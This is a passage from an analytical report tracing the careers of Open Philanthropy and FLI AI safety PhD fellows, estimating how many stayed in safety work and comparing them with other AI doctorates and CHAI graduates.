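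Davis also moved towards a company early, in a field that neither coding counts. Before starting his doctorate at Stanford in 2020, he worked on data centre projects at the investment firm KKR, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. He founded Foundry in September 2022, 17 months after the award. The company rents out GPUs, the specialised chips that researchers use to train AI models. Its origin is linked to his doctorate, since Sequoia's *Partnering with Mithril* describes Stanford students reserving scarce GPUs through a shared spreadsheet. *Introducing Foundry* (Davis, 2024) announced $80 million of investment, and *Foundry comes out of stealth with a $350 million valuation* (Garfinkle, 2024) reported on the launch. The company renamed itself Mithril in August 2025, and the investor Lightspeed still names him as chief executive on its page *Mithril*.

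Whether Davis finished his doctorate is unclear. Sequoia, another investor in the company, says only that he "was pursuing" one, while a speaker biography, RAISE Summit's *Jared Quincy Davis*, says he has it. Speaker biographies are often imprecise about unfinished degrees, but that doesn't settle the question. He would be coded the same way in either case, because renting out computing power serves safety researchers and everyone else alike.

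Tan Zhi-Xuan's career is closer to what Open Philanthropy's selection criteria described. In 2021 she was studying how a computer could infer people's goals and values from their behaviour, given that people reason imperfectly. She finished at MIT in 2025 and started that August at the National University of Singapore, where NUS's *TAN Zhi Xuan* lists AI safety and alignment among her research interests. In one strand of her work, a computer infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions before helping them. She mentored researchers on a summer programme run by PIBBSS, an alignment non-profit, from 2022 to 2024, and advises the organisation. However, there are explanations besides the fellowship for where she went, as she holds a joint post at an institute of A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency that gave her a scholarship in 2013.

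Adam Gleave is untraced under the dating rule. His award can have had little effect on his career, because it came too late to influence his choice of subject and can have changed his finances only briefly. He joined in his fifth year, the last that the award normally covered, so the money lasted a few months at most unless he got an extension. By then he had already produced his main results. He had developed EPIC, a way of comparing two reward functions (the scores a system is trained to maximize), and had shown that one game-playing program can beat another by behaving in a way that looks random. People in the field know him as a co-founder and the chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and hosts the recording of Burns's 2023 talk. If a dated page confirmed that job, Gleave would count as retained.

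Mu finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2023. A copy of his homepage and a page from CoCoLab, his former research group there, both list him at Anthropic. Neither page is dated, but the homepage includes *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper on getting round a model's safety training with a long series of examples, so it is from 2024 or later. His title, "member of technical staff", doesn't describe his work. The paper suggests a safety role, though one co-authored paper may not reflect what he mainly does.

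Jagadeesan is on the University of Pennsylvania's computer science faculty list (*Our Faculty*). The list gives no research subject, so her "arguable" rating is based on her plans in 2021, which covered fairness and the incentives that automated decisions create. Open Philanthropy was one of several funders of both her PhD and Mu's. According to Jagadeesan, her Open Philanthropy fellowship ran from 2021 to 2025, overlapping with a Berkeley fellowship that ended in 2023 and a fellowship for immigrants and their children that ended in 2022. Mu also had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation.

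Jin is the only Buterin fellow on record as having finished. The Future of Life Institute's page on the programme lists 11 papers by her Toronto lab under AI safety, including a benchmark of socially harmful requests, a study of why reasoning models contribute less than their share in cooperation games, and an analysis of how content moderation differs between countries. All of this work fits the broad coding, but some of it fits the narrow one only with a generous reading, because the harms involved fall short of catastrophe. When she won the awards in 2022, however, she explicitly described her research as work on alignment.

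Moore's Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography, *Jared Moore*, describes research on whether language models can reason about other minds and on their tendency to deceive. Before the fellowship, he had lectured at the University of Washington and worked at three AI organisations, which gave him more experience than most students. Duan's case is more unusual. Duan moved from FLI's 2023 class to its 2026 class, which suggests a doctorate that has only just begun or has restarted.

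### The eighteen others

The biographies for Open Philanthropy's 2022 class give some idea of how far along these fellows should be by now. FLI's list gives only a university and a class year for the Buterin fellows, but FLI's terms are enough to code them at the time of the award.

| Fellow | Award | University at the award | Stage at the award | Narrow coding at the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
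| Adam Gleave | Open Phil 2022 | Berkeley | fifth year | borderline |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Open Phil 2022, deferred to 2023 | Berkeley | enrolled | yes |
| Daniel Kunin | Open Phil 2022 | Stanford | enrolled | no |
| Lauro Langosco | Open Phil 2022 | Cambridge | enrolled | yes |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Open Phil 2022 | EPFL | enrolled | no |
| Qian Huang | Open Phil 2022 | Stanford | first year | borderline |
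| Cynthia Chen | both, 2022 | ETH Zurich | about to start | yes |
| Erik Jenner | both, 2022 | Berkeley | about to start | yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | both, 2022 | Berkeley | about to start | yes |
| Usman Anwar | both, 2022 | Cambridge | enrolled | yes |
| Erik Jones | Buterin 2022 | Berkeley | not stated | yes |
| Stephen Casper | Buterin 2022 | MIT | not stated | yes |
| Alexander Pan | Buterin 2022 | Berkeley | not stated | yes |
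| Caspar Oesterheld | Buterin 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | not stated | yes |
| Kayo Yin | Buterin 2023 | Berkeley | not stated | yes |
| Luke Bailey | Buterin 2024 | Stanford | not stated | yes |
| Angira Sharma | Buterin 2024 | Oxford | not stated | yes |
| Samyak Jain | Buterin 2025 | Berkeley | not stated | yes |

The fellows who were already enrolled at Cambridge and EPFL in 2022 have probably finished by now, since European doctorates tend to take three to five years. Jenner and Treutlein started later that year at Berkeley, where five or six years is normal, so if they stayed, both are only now entering their fifth year. Burns's Berkeley doctorate ended after about two years, and a university's name on a funder's page doesn't show whether a student is still there. None of the 18 is therefore counted as a current student.

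The borderline cases could also be coded either way. Huang, for instance, wanted machine reasoning to match human reasoning, which is alignment in one sense of the word but doesn't involve catastrophe or control.

### The tally

The first column counts the job each fellow took on leaving the doctorate, and the second counts where they are now.

| Destination | First job (26) | Now (26) |
|---|---|---|
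| Academic post | 3 (12%) | 3 (12%) |
| Safety role at a frontier AI company | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Capabilities role at a frontier AI company | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI company, kind of role unclear | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Safety non-profit or government body | 0 | 0 |
| Start-up or other industry | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Still studying | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Unconfirmed | 18 (69%) | 20 (77%) |

The zeros in the second column are due more to missing pages than to a lack of fellows in those jobs. Gleave would count in the non-profit row, and Mu may well still be at Anthropic. Academic posts probably look more common than they are, because universities publish staff lists and companies do not.

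Six fellows have left their doctorates. Under the broad coding, Zhi-Xuan and Jin are in safety work, Davis is not, Jagadeesan's case is arguable, and the status of Burns and Mu is unknown. Retention among the six is between 33% and 83%. Under the narrow coding, only Zhi-Xuan clearly counts, Jin's case is arguable, Burns and Mu are still unknown, and Davis and Jagadeesan do not count. Retention is then between 17% and 67%.

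Those rates leave out everyone still studying. Adding the two known students, first as if both will leave the field and then as if both will stay, widens the range in both directions. Adding the 18 untraced fellows in the same way makes the range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

| Fellows counted | Number | Broad coding | Narrow coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left their doctorates | 6 | 33–83% | 17–67% |
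| Also the two known students | 8 | 25–88% | 13–75% |
| Also the 18 untraced fellows | 26 | 8–96% | 4–92% |

The true figure for the whole group is unlikely to be near either end of the range. If every fellow kept the narrow coding they had at the award, between 69% and 81% would be in safety work, depending on three borderline cases. But that coding has already changed for two of the six leavers, Zhi-Xuan (from borderline to yes) and Jin (from yes to arguable).

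### Early leavers and unfinished doctorates

Finding the untraced fellows would narrow these ranges a great deal, but the results would still depend on when the fellows are counted, because when they leave is related to where they go. A company can hire a student in the second year of a doctorate, but a university will rarely appoint a professor who hasn't finished one. Early leavers therefore go mostly to companies, and the future professors are still studying at the time of the first count.

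Open Philanthropy's class of 2021, which had five fellows, is the only class from 2021 to 2025 in which every fellow has moved on to a job.

| End of year | Fellows who had moved on | To companies | To universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (Davis) | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 (Burns and Mu as well) | 3 (100%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 (Jagadeesan and Zhi-Xuan as well) | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |

At the end of 2023, every fellow who had moved on had gone to a company. Two years later the share was 60%. Nobody had left a company for a university, but the two fellows who were still studying in 2023 had finished and had not joined companies.

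The effect on retention in safety work is harder to predict, because fellows who leave their PhDs early don't necessarily leave safety. Burns left for work that fully meets the narrow coding, while Davis left for a business that meets neither coding. A count taken now would overstate retention if company safety teams hire mostly people who left their doctorates unfinished, and understate it if students who lose interest in safety leave first. Two cases are too few to show which path is more common.

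Following each class from a fixed starting point would avoid most of the distortion. A funder could measure what share of everyone who began a doctorate in 2022 was in safety work six years later, including students who hadn't finished in the total but reporting them separately. Such a count can't be complete for some time, because Moore and Jain joined in 2025 on awards that cover up to five years. Some of these doctorates could run until about 2030, and Duan's could run longer. The group will also stay small, because FLI is not taking applications this autumn.

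When a student leaves after two years, the funder presumably stops paying the stipend and fees. If so, Burns's award cost well under half of the full sum, and dividing the announced total by the number of fellows overstates what the funder paid for him. Neither funder publishes what it paid each fellow.

### The two kinds of selection

The Buterin fellows and Open Philanthropy's more broadly chosen classes of 2021 and 2022 are too few to show whether narrower selection keeps more people in the field. If the five people who hold both awards count as Buterin fellows, the two groups have 15 and 11 people.

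| | Buterin fellows, 2022–2025 | Open Phil only, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 15 | 11 |
| Met the narrow coding at the award | 15 | 3, plus 3 borderline |
| On record as having left the doctorate | 1 | 5 |
| Of those, in safety work now, broad coding | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Of those, in safety work now, narrow coding | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 |

The only Buterin fellow in the comparison, Jin, also held the Open Philanthropy award, so the table provides almost no evidence about which kind of selection works better. It mostly reflects that Open Philanthropy's fellows started earlier. All five of Open Philanthropy's traced leavers come from the class of 2021, while seven of the 15 Buterin fellows joined in 2023 or later.

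Even with complete career data, it would be hard to tell whether the two kinds of selection affect who stays in safety work. Suppose someone traced all 26 fellows and found 12 of the 15 Buterin fellows (80%) in safety work, against five of the other 11 (45%). That difference would be large in practice, but if the kind of selection had no effect on who stays, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in ten, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups. The test also treats each career as independent, although some are linked. For example, Krueger's two students are in different groups, and whatever his lab does to keep people in alignment presumably affects both.

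The groups also differ in ways unrelated to selection. The Buterin fellows were already closer to AI safety work when they started, so a higher rate among them could mean only that they continued what they were already doing. FLI's pledge about company pay can also make some destinations less attractive to them. Five fellows belong to both programmes, and counting them only in the other one would leave ten Buterin fellows, none of whom is recorded as having finished.

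## What the funders wanted and how they judged the results

Open Philanthropy's published aims for its fellowship did not require fellows to work on AI safety. A fellow who went on to study speech in the brain or run a software company could still have done what the funder hoped for. But FLI's fellowship paid only for research on existential safety. Neither funder appears to have published an assessment with career figures. The best evidence of how they saw their programmes comes from their web pages, two exchanges on a public forum, and their later funding decisions.

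### Open Philanthropy's aims

When it announced the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy wrote that AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. It thought the changes would most likely be good for people but saw significant risks. The fellowship was meant to support a small group of promising researchers and to build a community "with a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and act however they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI.

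Each aim implies a different test of success. The last column shows the results of these tests for the eight fellows from 2018 to 2020 whose current jobs are confirmed.

| Aim | What would count as success | The eight confirmed fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Support promising researchers | a career in good research, on any subject | seven have jobs that include research |
| Build a community | fellows who advise, help or work with one another | almost no public evidence |
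| Let fellows choose their research | a considered choice of subject, whatever it is | public records don't show it |
| Improve outcomes from advanced AI | work that makes the effects of AI better | three meet the broad coding, none clearly the narrow one |

Open Philanthropy selected these eight people for academic excellence, so most of them would probably have become researchers without its help. Seven out of eight is therefore weaker evidence that the funding worked than it looks. The exception, Aidan Gomez, runs a company that trains language models.

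The community aim is harder to check. Open Philanthropy planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year, but public records don't show who came or what followed. Some fellows have links to each other. Chris Maddison co-supervised Dami Choi, for example, and Gomez's company has proposed to buy the one Stanislav Fort co-founded. Either link could easily have formed without the fellowship, since Maddison and Choi were both at Toronto and Gomez and Fort work in the same industry.

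The broad mandate is the hardest aim to judge because a job record doesn't show why a fellow chose the work. Jon Gauthier, for example, planned to work on interpretable language systems and now studies how the brain handles language. He did what Open Philanthropy asked if he considered the risks of AI and decided that he could do more good in neuroscience, but not if he simply lost interest in those risks. Almost any career could fit the mandate, so a fit is weak evidence that the programme worked.

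Open Philanthropy did give applicants some direction, through a list of research topics centred on alignment. Open Philanthropy had gathered them from its technical advisers, who were researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers interested in alignment. Many of the topics fell into three groups:

- Reward learning: teaching a system goals that are too complex to write down. A system told only to maximise the money in a bank account, for instance, might commit crimes to do it.
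- Reliability: making sure that a system still behaves as intended in situations that its training didn't cover, or that someone has designed to manipulate it.
- Interpretability: making a model's inner workings clear enough for people to judge when to trust it.

The broad coding also includes reliability and interpretability, so Open Philanthropy thought at least some of this work mattered for alignment. But it added the condition that a satisfactory method should still work on AI systems far more capable than their designers. This standard is stricter than the broad coding and looser than the narrow one, because it depends on what a method can do, whatever the researcher's motive. Aditi Raghunathan's research on models that face unfamiliar data fits the reliability group closely. Whether her methods would work on such powerful systems is a technical question, and we can't tell from her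 job title.

The surviving version of the list mentions Anthropic, which launched publicly in May 2021, after Open Philanthropy had chosen that year's class. Only applicants for the last class could therefore have used this version, though earlier ones may have been similar. Open Philanthropy also told applicants that the topics were only examples and that it welcomed other ideas.

### The 2019 forum exchange

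The clearest public statement of what Open Philanthropy did not expect from its fellows comes from a 2019 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A pseudonymous user, anon-a, argued that funders should offer scholarships to AI safety PhD students in general, since they already supported particular groups of early-career researchers, such as Open Philanthropy's fellows and some doctoral scholars at Oxford. Anon-a thought the worldwide pool of safety-minded PhD students, which included these groups, was not much weaker on average, so it was worth funding if they were. Anon-a added that students with their own funding could negotiate for better supervisors, better universities and more freedom.

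The post answered several objections. A funder could avoid attracting only students whom nobody else would fund by requiring a place at one of the ten best universities. Reviewing roughly 100 applications a year would take little time compared with the research that about three extra students might do over five years. Some people would rather give the money to professors and let them choose students, but anon-a thought an interested student was one of the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic.

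Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, replied. Open Philanthropy later named her as one of two staff members responsible for the 2020 class. She didn't set out the full case for the fellowship, but she corrected one assumption by saying that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She also said that anon-a needed much more evidence to claim that a large group is nearly as strong on average as a select group within it, and doubted that more students from top universities were heading for AI safety than for economics. Anon-a explained that the comparison was with economists who study the long-term future, and agreed to set the fellows aside. If Open Philanthropy didn't expect safety research from them, anon-a reasoned, its reasons for funding them must be "quite different".

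The fellows' biographies support Olsson's account of the fellowship. Of the 15 people in the classes of 2018 and 2019, only Smitha Milli clearly met the narrow coding at the time of the award. Open Philanthropy also seems to have funded students separately to build up the safety field. In 2018 it reportedly gave two AI researchers about $159,000 over two years, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". The source for this grant is Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, a third-party copy of the grant description that may contain errors but is consistent with Olsson's account.

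Another commenter suggested that the fellowship, which went to researchers who were already highly prestigious, might mostly be meant to buy prestige for AI safety. The award would then succeed if talented people became associated with concern about advanced AI and made the subject more respectable, even if they never worked on it. Gauthier's announcement of his award mentioned the short- and long-term risks of AI, which fits this theory. But prestige can also work against a funder's goals. Gomez, for example, publicly opposes other companies' calls for a regulated slowdown. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have given prestige as a reason, so this is one commenter's guess.

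The same commenter doubted that scholarships give students much freedom, especially in the United States, where good candidates rarely go without funding. Even students with their own money usually need to work on something that excites their supervisor to get much support. But the commenter thought money could help safety students a lot by saving them time, for example by paying for a shorter commute. Anon-a replied that the scholarships would go to students who chose supervisors interested in safety, such as Jacob Steinhardt, who later worked with Meena Jagadeesan and Collin Burns. The scheme would offer at most three scholarships a year, so it would need to find only a few good students without funding. Anon-a also thought PhD students were more likely than independent researchers or master's students to stay in AI safety, but gave no figures.

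A third person similarly guessed that money accounted for perhaps 15% of the impact of programmes for doctoral students and early-career researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied extreme risks. If something similar were true of Open Philanthropy's fellowship, the community would matter more than the stipend, and records of payments and jobs would leave out most of the fellowship's effect.

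FLI's fellowship, which began two years later, was much closer to anon-a's proposal, because it paid only for existential safety research and excluded current students who already had funding for it. FLI has also required supervisors to confirm that they would support the research, which partly addresses the worry about freedom. Its first round drew about as many applications as anon-a had imagined. The commenter's doubts apply more to Open Philanthropy's award, because it accepted students who already had funding.

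The disagreement came up again after Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 class. A forum user who worked on AI risk said the selection gave a lot of weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications but very little to the relevance of their research. The user had come across only a few of the fellows' papers in their own work, and expected excellent researchers in unrelated areas to accept the money without changing direction much. Olsson answered that the fellowship was a community as well as a set of scholarships, and "a multi-year project, built slowly".

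The careers known so far fit the critic's prediction better, with Ethan Perez as the likely exception. Olsson's answer is harder to test, because a community may take many years to show results and this one stopped adding members after 2022.

### The end of the Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's grants list includes a class for every year from 2018 to 2022 and none after that. Nothing in the October 2021 call for the last class suggested that the programme was about to end. Web searches found no closing notice, and neither the fellowship's pages nor later calls for proposals explain why it ended. An explanation could exist elsewhere, such as in an annual review for another year or a staff member's post. Open Philanthropy may also have reviewed the fellowship privately.

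*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) summarises what each of Open Philanthropy's programmes did in 2023. The summary of the AI programme covers grants for research projects and institutions, and two new calls for proposals, one for tests of AI agents and one for research on the effects of language models. A separate summary covers grants for career transitions, research mentorship and university groups. Neither summary mentions the fellowship.

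A shortage of money may have contributed to the fellowship's end. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and that early in 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments to work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. A call for a 2023 class would normally have gone out in October 2022, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. But the fellowship did not return, even though by March 2024 the assets had recovered about half of the loss and Open Philanthropy was hiring more staff for this area. A shortage of money can therefore explain a missed year more easily than a permanent end.

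Open Philanthropy did explain why it closed another programme, the Century Fellowship, which gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to work on problems that could affect the long-term future. In a note on *The Century Fellowship*, it wrote that in almost all cases it had come to prefer grants that were shorter or tied to specific activities, which made a separate fellowship a less efficient use of staff time. The AI fellowship lasted longer and was tied to no activity beyond the doctorate, so the same reasoning would count heavily against it. But applications to the Century Fellowship closed in September 2023, more than a year after the last AI class, and Open Philanthropy didn't link the two decisions.

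Its later AI grants followed the pattern described in that note. In a call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025, now on the website of Coefficient Giving, the funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months, about four and a half times the cost of all five classes of fellows. Grants could range from credits for using AI models to money for starting a research organisation. The funder also wrote that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work, but it gave no numbers. An advantage of grants for specific safety projects is that the funder can see from the application whether the work is about safety.

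Some PhD students could still get Open Philanthropy's career development and transition funding, which covered tuition, according to the Century Fellowship page. Some people who might have become AI fellows after 2022 may have received that funding instead, so any comparison of the number of doctorates Open Philanthropy funded before and after 2022 would need to include them.

### FLI's results and its pause

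The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has stated its aim more narrowly, as a thriving existential safety research community without financial conflicts of interest. Retention under the narrow coding is therefore a reasonable measure of its success, but FLI hasn't published a retention figure. The "Results" section of its PhD fellowship page lists 15 publications but no career outcomes.

Eleven of the 15 papers come from Zhijing Jin's lab in Toronto. The other four, all from 2023, involve Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar and Yawen Duan. The list therefore covers five of the 15 fellows in the classes up to 2025. The other ten have almost certainly published too, so the list reflects who sent FLI their papers more than who did the most research. It also mixes papers by fellows with those by a professor's students, and it doesn't show what anyone would have written without the award.

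Casper, Chen and Anwar were at universities in three countries when they joined the class of 2022, and all three worked on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI systems with human feedback. This is slight evidence of a community among the fellows, but the paper has many other authors, and the three may have met through the wider alignment field.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in *Fellowships* that its fellows have had "a deep and lasting impact" by advancing research, joining leading institutions and strengthening the supply of talent. It gives no figures and names no institutions. These presumably don't include the leading AI companies, since FLI's pledge discourages fellows from working for most of them.

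FLI closed its most recent round to PhD applicants on 21 November 2025 and to postdocs on 5 January 2026. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026 because it wants to reassess the programme's direction, and it has given no date for a decision. The pause covers all its fellowships, including the one for US-China AI governance. It doesn't seem to affect awards already decided, since FLI added two students to the class of 2026 after announcing the pause.

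The pause was still in place in October, and news searches have found no sign of a reopening. In late 2026 the Future of Life Institute home page listed an assembly, a declaration, a campaign and an index that rates AI companies on safety as its recent projects. It didn't list fellowships, but because the list is so short, this is only weak evidence about their future.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also stopped paying tuition and living stipends, though it has kept its PhD fellowship for research on how AI systems and people can work together. In *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the foundation offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but gives no reason for the change.

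### The records a real evaluation needs

FLI could use its pause to collect the information it needs to judge whether the fellowship worked. Most of it is easy to gather at the right time but hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | When to collect it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores and final ranking for every applicant | at selection | who narrowly missed an award, and whether high scores predicted good work |
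| Other funding and PhD offers | on the application form | whether the award changed a student's options |
| Planned research and career | on the application form | whether a fellow entered safety work or was already in it |
| Employer, main task and reasons for any change | every year | first jobs, moves within companies and people who leave and come back |
| Dates and amounts of payments | as the funder makes them | the real cost of each fellow, including those who leave early |
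| Help and joint work between fellows | every year | whether a community formed |
| The same yearly job data for rejected applicants | every year | what happened to similar people without the award |

The scores and the data on rejected applicants are the most valuable, because applicants who narrowly missed an award are the most like the fellows and so make a fair comparison. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications for its first four classes and gave about 30 awards, leaving about 1,100 unsuccessful applications, some probably from people who applied twice. It could trace just the 20 highest-ranked unsuccessful applicants from each of the five years, 100 people in total. At an hour each, finding their current jobs would take one person about two and a half weeks.

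FLI is well placed to compare its fellows with the applicants it turned down. It reimburses shortlisted applicants' university application fees, so it must have had contact details for at least some of those it rejected. It also had 25 outside academics judge the first round. If it kept their scores, it could compare the students who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

The yearly job data should record each person's main task as well as their employer, and should continue for several years after graduation. Open Philanthropy would also have needed to ask its fellows every year which research they thought most valuable and why. Their answers would be the most direct evidence of whether they used the broad mandate as Open Philanthropy intended.

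In surveys of this kind, fellows may feel they owe the funder a reply, while rejected applicants have little reason to answer, and people who have left research may be the least likely to respond. A funder could reduce this bias by asking every applicant for permission to contact them later, paying a small fee for each reply, and checking public pages for information on those who don't respond. It should also decide what will count as success before it sees the results, because with aims as broad as Open Philanthropy's, almost any group of talented people can be said to have succeeded in some sense.

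Job histories can still be collected for the classes already chosen. The hardest thing to find out now is what each applicant would have done without the award, because people's memories of their old plans tend to shift towards what they ended up doing. The best time to ask was on the application form, and neither funder has said publicly whether it asked then.

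## Comparison with other AI doctorates and other safety programmes

Neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI has published the career outcomes of the applicants it turned down, so this section compares the fellows with three less similar groups: everyone who earns an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada, doctoral graduates of a Berkeley centre for alignment research, and alumni of short safety programmes. The figures for all AI doctorates are the most reliable, but they don't show whether graduates work on safety. The figures for short programmes do, but they come mostly from alumni who chose to answer a questionnaire or list the programme on a public profile.

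### New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada

In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the two countries went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government, according to *Education* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The remaining 4% or so were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. The data come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments about their graduates.

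The chapter's text gives different figures for industry, 65% in 2024 and 77% in 2022. These exclude graduates who were in none of the three sectors, so they are not comparable with the 62.75%. The counts below are comparable across years, and the shares are percentages of graduates who went into one of the three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share | Academia share |
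|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% | 26% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% | 30% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 33% |

Industry's share of new PhDs has fallen by 12 points since 2022, although companies hired slightly more of them, 288 in 2024 compared with 280 in 2022. The number going into academia rose from 79 to 145 over the same period. One of the chapter's highlights describes industry's share as flat, which must be a mistake for the number hired. The same highlight attributes all of the growth to academia, which took 66 of the 80 extra graduates.

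The index's 2021 edition reported 2019 shares of 65.7% for industry and 23.7% for academia. These match the counts above if the total is about 274 graduates, including the 25 or so outside the three sectors. On that basis, industry's share was only three points lower in 2024 than in 2019, and 2022 looks like an unusually strong year for industry hiring. A fellow who graduated in 2022 therefore faced a different job market from one who graduated in 2024.

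These figures cannot show retention in safety work, because they record which sector graduates enter, not what they work on. Aditi Raghunathan and Chris Maddison would both count as academia, though only her research meets the broad coding. The chart also has no column for non-profits, where a good deal of safety research takes place.

The survey also covers only people who finish a doctorate, so it would not include Collin Burns, who almost certainly left his for OpenAI. It would also miss the 12 of the 51 fellows who were at European universities when they won their awards. It records only where graduates went straight after the degree, so it would not count someone who moved into safety two years later as a safety researcher. Estimating a base rate for safety work would require sampling AI PhDs and reading their work.

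### Whom companies hire

The average new PhD is also a poor benchmark for students chosen by a funder for academic excellence, since companies look for many of the same qualities. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' moves from universities to companies through the affiliations listed on their papers. They collected about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and kept the 60,701 authors they could follow for at least five years. About 89% of these researchers had worked only outside industry, 3% had worked only in industry, and 8% had moved from academia to a company.

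The 8% is lower than the 63% of new PhDs who go into industry partly because the study covers anyone who had published with AI methods over two decades, in any country, including many established academics. The 8% is also too low because the study misses people who stop publishing when they join a company.

The team then estimated how a researcher's record affected their chance of moving to a company in a given year. Researchers tended to move early in their careers. The team's coefficients imply that publishing on deep learning raised the chance by about 76%, but only by about 19% after controlling for citations, output and co-authors. A researcher at the top of the year's citation ranking was about 78% more likely to move than one at the bottom. For a given level of citations, each extra paper in a year lowered the chance by about 5%, so companies seem to have valued influential work over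 a large number of papers.

A quarter of AI researchers who changed jobs from the five highest-ranked universities went to industry, a larger share than from lower-ranked universities. The main sources of moves to industry included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, where 21 of the 51 fellows were studying when they won their awards. The biggest destinations were technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

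Most fellows were early in their careers, worked on machine learning and came from universities like these. They would probably have gone to companies more often than the average new PhD even without an award. Michael Janner's move from Berkeley to OpenAI is roughly what one would expect from the study, and it is weak evidence that the fellowship failed to keep him in academia.

Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who had moved to a company with a similar one who had stayed in academia. After the move, the company researchers ranked about five percentage points higher for citations. The advantage then shrank by about 0.7 points a year and was gone after roughly ten years. A funder that judged fellows by citations two or three years after graduation would therefore see the advantage of a company career near its peak.

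The study's data end in 2020, before the hiring rush that followed ChatGPT, which limits comparison with the fellows. The study also sorted employers with a list of terms typical of universities and government agencies, so it may have counted independent safety non-profits as companies.

### Graduates of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016 by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a closer comparison because its doctoral students work alongside safety researchers whether or not they hold a fellowship. It had roughly 25 PhD students in late 2021.

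*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists six students who finished between July 2020 and December 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc, which leaves five doctorates. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) names four more graduates from the year to May 2023. One of those four, Adam Gleave, is an Open Phil AI Fellow, so the two reports together give eight graduates who were not fellows. Neither report covers January to April 2022, so the count may be missing someone.

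| Graduate | First job on record | Destination | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | research scientist, DeepMind | safety role at a frontier AI company | yes | yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | assistant professor, MIT | academic post | yes | yes |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | postdoc, Cornell Tech | academic post | no | yes |
| Vael Gates | postdoc, Stanford | academic post | unknown | unknown |
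| Thanard Kurutach | research scientist, Cruise | other industry | no | no |
| Michael Dennis | DeepMind, role not given | frontier AI company, role unclear | unknown | unknown |
| Paria Rashidinejad | postdoc, Berkeley | academic post | arguable | arguable |
| Andrea Bajcsy | professor, Carnegie Mellon | academic post | unknown | unknown |

Only Shah took an explicitly safety-focused role, joining DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Hadfield-Menell's coding relies on his dissertation on the alignment problem, and Gilbert's on a doctorate in machine ethics. Rashidinejad stayed to work with Russell, but her listed papers are mostly about how systems can learn from data others have already collected. Cruise was a self-driving car company.

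Under the narrow coding, between two and six of the eight (25% to 75%) took a first job in safety work, and under the broad coding between three and seven did (38% to 88%). These ranges overlap heavily with those for the six later fellows who have left their doctorates (17% to 67% and 33% to 83%). Students who were already at a safety centre but held neither fellowship seem to have gone into safety work about as often as fellows did, though the numbers are far too small to rule out a large difference either way.

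Russell's 2023 report also lists FAR.AI as Gleave's destination after his doctorate, which supports the record of his first job but is too old to confirm his current one. CHAI's *Our People* lists him as a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023. He had been at the centre for about five years before Open Philanthropy chose him, so if any institution deserves credit for his path into safety, CHAI has a better claim than Open Philanthropy.

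Including Gleave, 16 fellows from all the classes have a first job on record.

| Group | People | University | Company | Non-profit, government or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, 2024 | about 459 | 32% | 63% | 6% |
| CHAI graduates who were not fellows | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3 (38%) | 0 |
| Fellows with a first job on record | 16 | 7 (44%) | 7 (44%) | 2 (13%) |

Fellows appear to have taken university jobs more often than other new PhDs, even though their backgrounds should have made them more attractive to companies. But if each of the 16 fellows had a 30% chance of a university job, about the usual rate, seven or more would take one about 18% of the time. University staff are also easier to trace than company staff, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A funder that selects for academic excellence may also pick more future professors.

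The CHAI graduates went to universities even more often. Several of the same explanations apply, and the group is half the size. It is also not an unfunded comparison group, because the centre relied mainly on gifts from donors interested in AI safety.

### Short safety programmes

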